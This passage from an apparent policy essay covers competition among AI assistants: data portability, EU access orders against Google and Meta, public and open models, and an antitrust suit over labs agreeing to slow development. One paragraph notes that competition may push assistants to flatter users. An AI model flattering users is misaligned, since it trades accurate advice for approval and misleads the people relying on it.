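The UK took a narrower step on 17 June 2026, when the CMA legally required Google to offer its previously voluntary tool for transferring search data. A user signs up with another company, connects her Google account and authorises the transfer. The CMA lists cashback, discounts and travel suggestions as examples of what she could get. Its announcement doesn't mention conversations with assistants, so the patient could transfer her searches for "knee surgery recovery" but not the long discussion that followed.

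If portability did extend to assistants, it would make leaving one easier. Regulators could also require exports to separate what the user wrote from what the assistant concluded. The patient could then take her medical history to a new assistant without the old one's opinion of her, so the old one's mistakes would be less likely to carry over.

### Getting onto the phone and into the chat

A rival assistant is of little use for a quick question if it is hard to reach on a phone. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android's features as its own (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). About 60% of EU smartphone users have an Android device. They will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they now wake Google's by saying "Hey Google", and have it book a taxi or suggest replies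 in other apps.

The legal basis is the DMA. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, argues that rules set in advance, like these, suit the problem better than antitrust cases, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. The Commission reached its Android decision in under six months but does not expect users to benefit until July 2027. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) gives August 2027 as the deadline for most features and August 2028 for waking an assistant by voice.

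Google opposed the order, warning that giving outside apps such deep access to the phone would bypass safeguards and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The company has an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, but the danger is real, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if somebody took control of it.

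The final order partly reflects this concern. For five features, including control of other apps and access to data stored on the phone, Google may require rivals to be certified, either by Google or by a body it has approved. It can also suspend a certified rival if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. According to the analysis published by Wolters Kluwer, these five features are among the most valuable for a competitor, and conditions such as "advanced reasoning capabilities" are hard for a regulator to check. A certifier independent of Google could address the security risk without letting one competitor judge the others.

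The certified features matter less to the patient who only wants advice. She needs to be able to call up a second assistant easily, and the order doesn't require certification for that. Certification matters more when she wants the assistant to find the surgeon's letter on her phone or book her physiotherapy.

Two parts of the Commission's package could increase competition between assistants but also make them more alike. The first lets rivals use the AI models that Google builds into Android. A small provider could save money by running its assistant on one of these models, but its answers would share that model's mistakes. The second part, a separate decision made the same day, requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, including with chatbots that offer search. This should help them find better pages, but if several providers use Google's data to decide which pages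 are relevant, they may all show the patient the same article about knees.

Messaging apps raise the same issue. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left only Meta AI. It let them back in March 2026 for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission's investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules.

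Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the decision let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid service for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission wanted to prevent damage that a later ruling couldn't undo, though free access for companies of that size does look generous, and a regulated price might be fairer in the long run. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that in the full decision the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out.

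The UK has been gentler, accepting commitments from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms, including on access to features of Apple's devices. The US has no equivalent of the DMA, so access there depends mostly on lawsuits, such as the Justice Department's 2024 suit against Apple over iPhone restrictions. Judge Mehta's remedy also requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

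### Public and open models

All of these measures depend on companies wanting to build rival assistants. A government can instead pay for a model that might not otherwise exist. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with public weights and documented training data. The EU funds OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages. In the US, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in 2025 for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. The British government has mainly funded computing power and domestic companies.

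Public money could pay for an adviser that doesn't depend on advertisers or investors. A government could still steer it, because a minister who wanted the bus tax to pass could pressure a public adviser as an owner could pressure a private one. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and many countries try to limit it with independent boards and funding that a government can't easily cut.

Research on broadcasting gives some reason for optimism. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran et al., 2009) compared four countries and found that people in Denmark and Finland, which have strong public broadcasters, knew more about public affairs than Americans did. The knowledge gap between more and less educated people was also smaller there. The countries differ in many other ways, including their schools, so broadcasting may explain only part of this. The Danish and Finnish channels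 also had large audiences, and a public assistant with few users would have no such effect.

Open weights offer a different protection because once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a foreign government can easily take it away. A local hospital or library could keep running it after a dispute like the one that cut off foreign users of Claude in June 2026. Küsters and Kullas consider open models such as DeepSeek and Llama viable alternatives to closed models. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its paperwork. But ten assistants built on the same open model are likely to share its errors. A public project would add more to the variety of advice if it collected evidence that commercial developers lack, such as long-term results from patients who chose exercise over surgery.

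### Would fewer, larger developers give better advice?

Training a leading model is expensive, and a policy that splits the money and data among more developers could make every assistant worse. Suppose one large developer could build an assistant that correctly answers 90% of two-option questions, while two smaller developers could each reach only 85%. A patient who uses just one of the smaller assistants would get five fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

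If she uses both and their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of questions and are right on 97% of those. They disagree on the other 25.5%, and she has to settle about 70% of those correctly to match the larger developer's 90%. If she settles 80% correctly, she reaches 92.7%. But people who don't compare answers remain at 85%, so about two-thirds of users would have to compare them before the average user did better than 90%. And if the two assistants were wrong together on 7% of questions instead of 2%, even people who compared answers and settled 80% of the disagreements correctly would reach only 89.8%.

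The numbers are invented, but they show that the accuracy argument for having more providers depends on how many people compare providers, unlike the argument that users should be able to leave one.

The trade-off may also be smaller in practice. Küsters and Kullas found that several developers already compete closely. More efficient training has also made smaller models more useful. Keeping existing companies separate sacrifices little accuracy if they are about equally good. The objection is stronger against breaking up a successful developer or subsidising a tenth one.

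Competition can also encourage providers to flatter users, and a choice screen could make this worse if people choose the assistant they find most pleasant in a short trial. The CMA's proposed test-drive would show the patient how an assistant writes but not whether its advice about knees is accurate. A regulator could put independent accuracy scores next to each assistant's name on the screen, at least for medical and other questions with known answers.

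### When safety needs rivals to agree

Having more competitors may also lead companies to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much precaution to take, which slows it down, and the winner's choice determines how safe the result is. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. In the model, the danger is also greater when teams know how far along their rivals are.

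Developers could agree to slow down together, but competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The four want to represent all paying subscribers in the US.

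Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on a single day. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three replied that they agreed. The lawsuit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked for government support.

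The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove an agreement. If there was one, safety might be a weak defence. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competition law doesn't let an industry decide that competition is bad for the public.

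The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they aren't against the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If a law limited every developer, the companies wouldn't need a private agreement. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs or "at least" enabled them. But a new law could take years, and the companies believe the danger may come sooner.

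A case about diesel cars shows how a regulator can distinguish useful cooperation from harmful cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission also told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as agreeing on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

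A government could similarly allow AI developers to share warnings about dangerous behaviour, agree on tests and coordinate a pause under public supervision, while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers. It should also forbid agreements on how assistants answer ordinary questions about medicine or politics. The voter loses little if every developer uses the same test for whether a model can help build a weapon, but much more if they agree on which arguments about taxes count as reasonable.

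### From available to consulted

An experiment in China shows that access to other sources can have little effect on its own. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship. Nearly half never used them, and hardly any of the others looked at foreign news. For a few months, the researchers also rewarded some students for answering quiz questions whose answers appeared on foreign news sites. Many of these students kept reading the sites after the rewards ended, and their knowledge and political opinions changed substantially.

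The students lived under censorship, so foreign news probably differed more from the news they already had than a second assistant would differ from the first. But the result matches the search experiment, in which people changed their minds about Bing after using it for two weeks. Keeping several assistants on the market may do little for people's judgment until something gets them to try a second one.

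Governments can gently encourage people to consult more than one assistant. When a health service writes to offer a patient surgery, it could suggest that she ask two assistants from different developers about it and bring both answers to the appointment. A library could offer several assistants on its computers, including one that people would otherwise have to pay for, and teach visitors how to compare them. Schools could set exercises in which students find out which of two conflicting answers is right.

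Stronger measures carry more risk. If a law made every assistant attach a rival's answer to its own, somebody would have to decide which rival and on which questions. Many people would stop reading the second answer, as they do with cookie notices, and a government could use the rule to promote an assistant it preferred. To learn how much encouragement people need, researchers could offer some patients free access to a second assistant and others the same access plus a few weeks of guidance in comparing answers, then check a year later how many in each group still ask for a second opinion before a medical decision.
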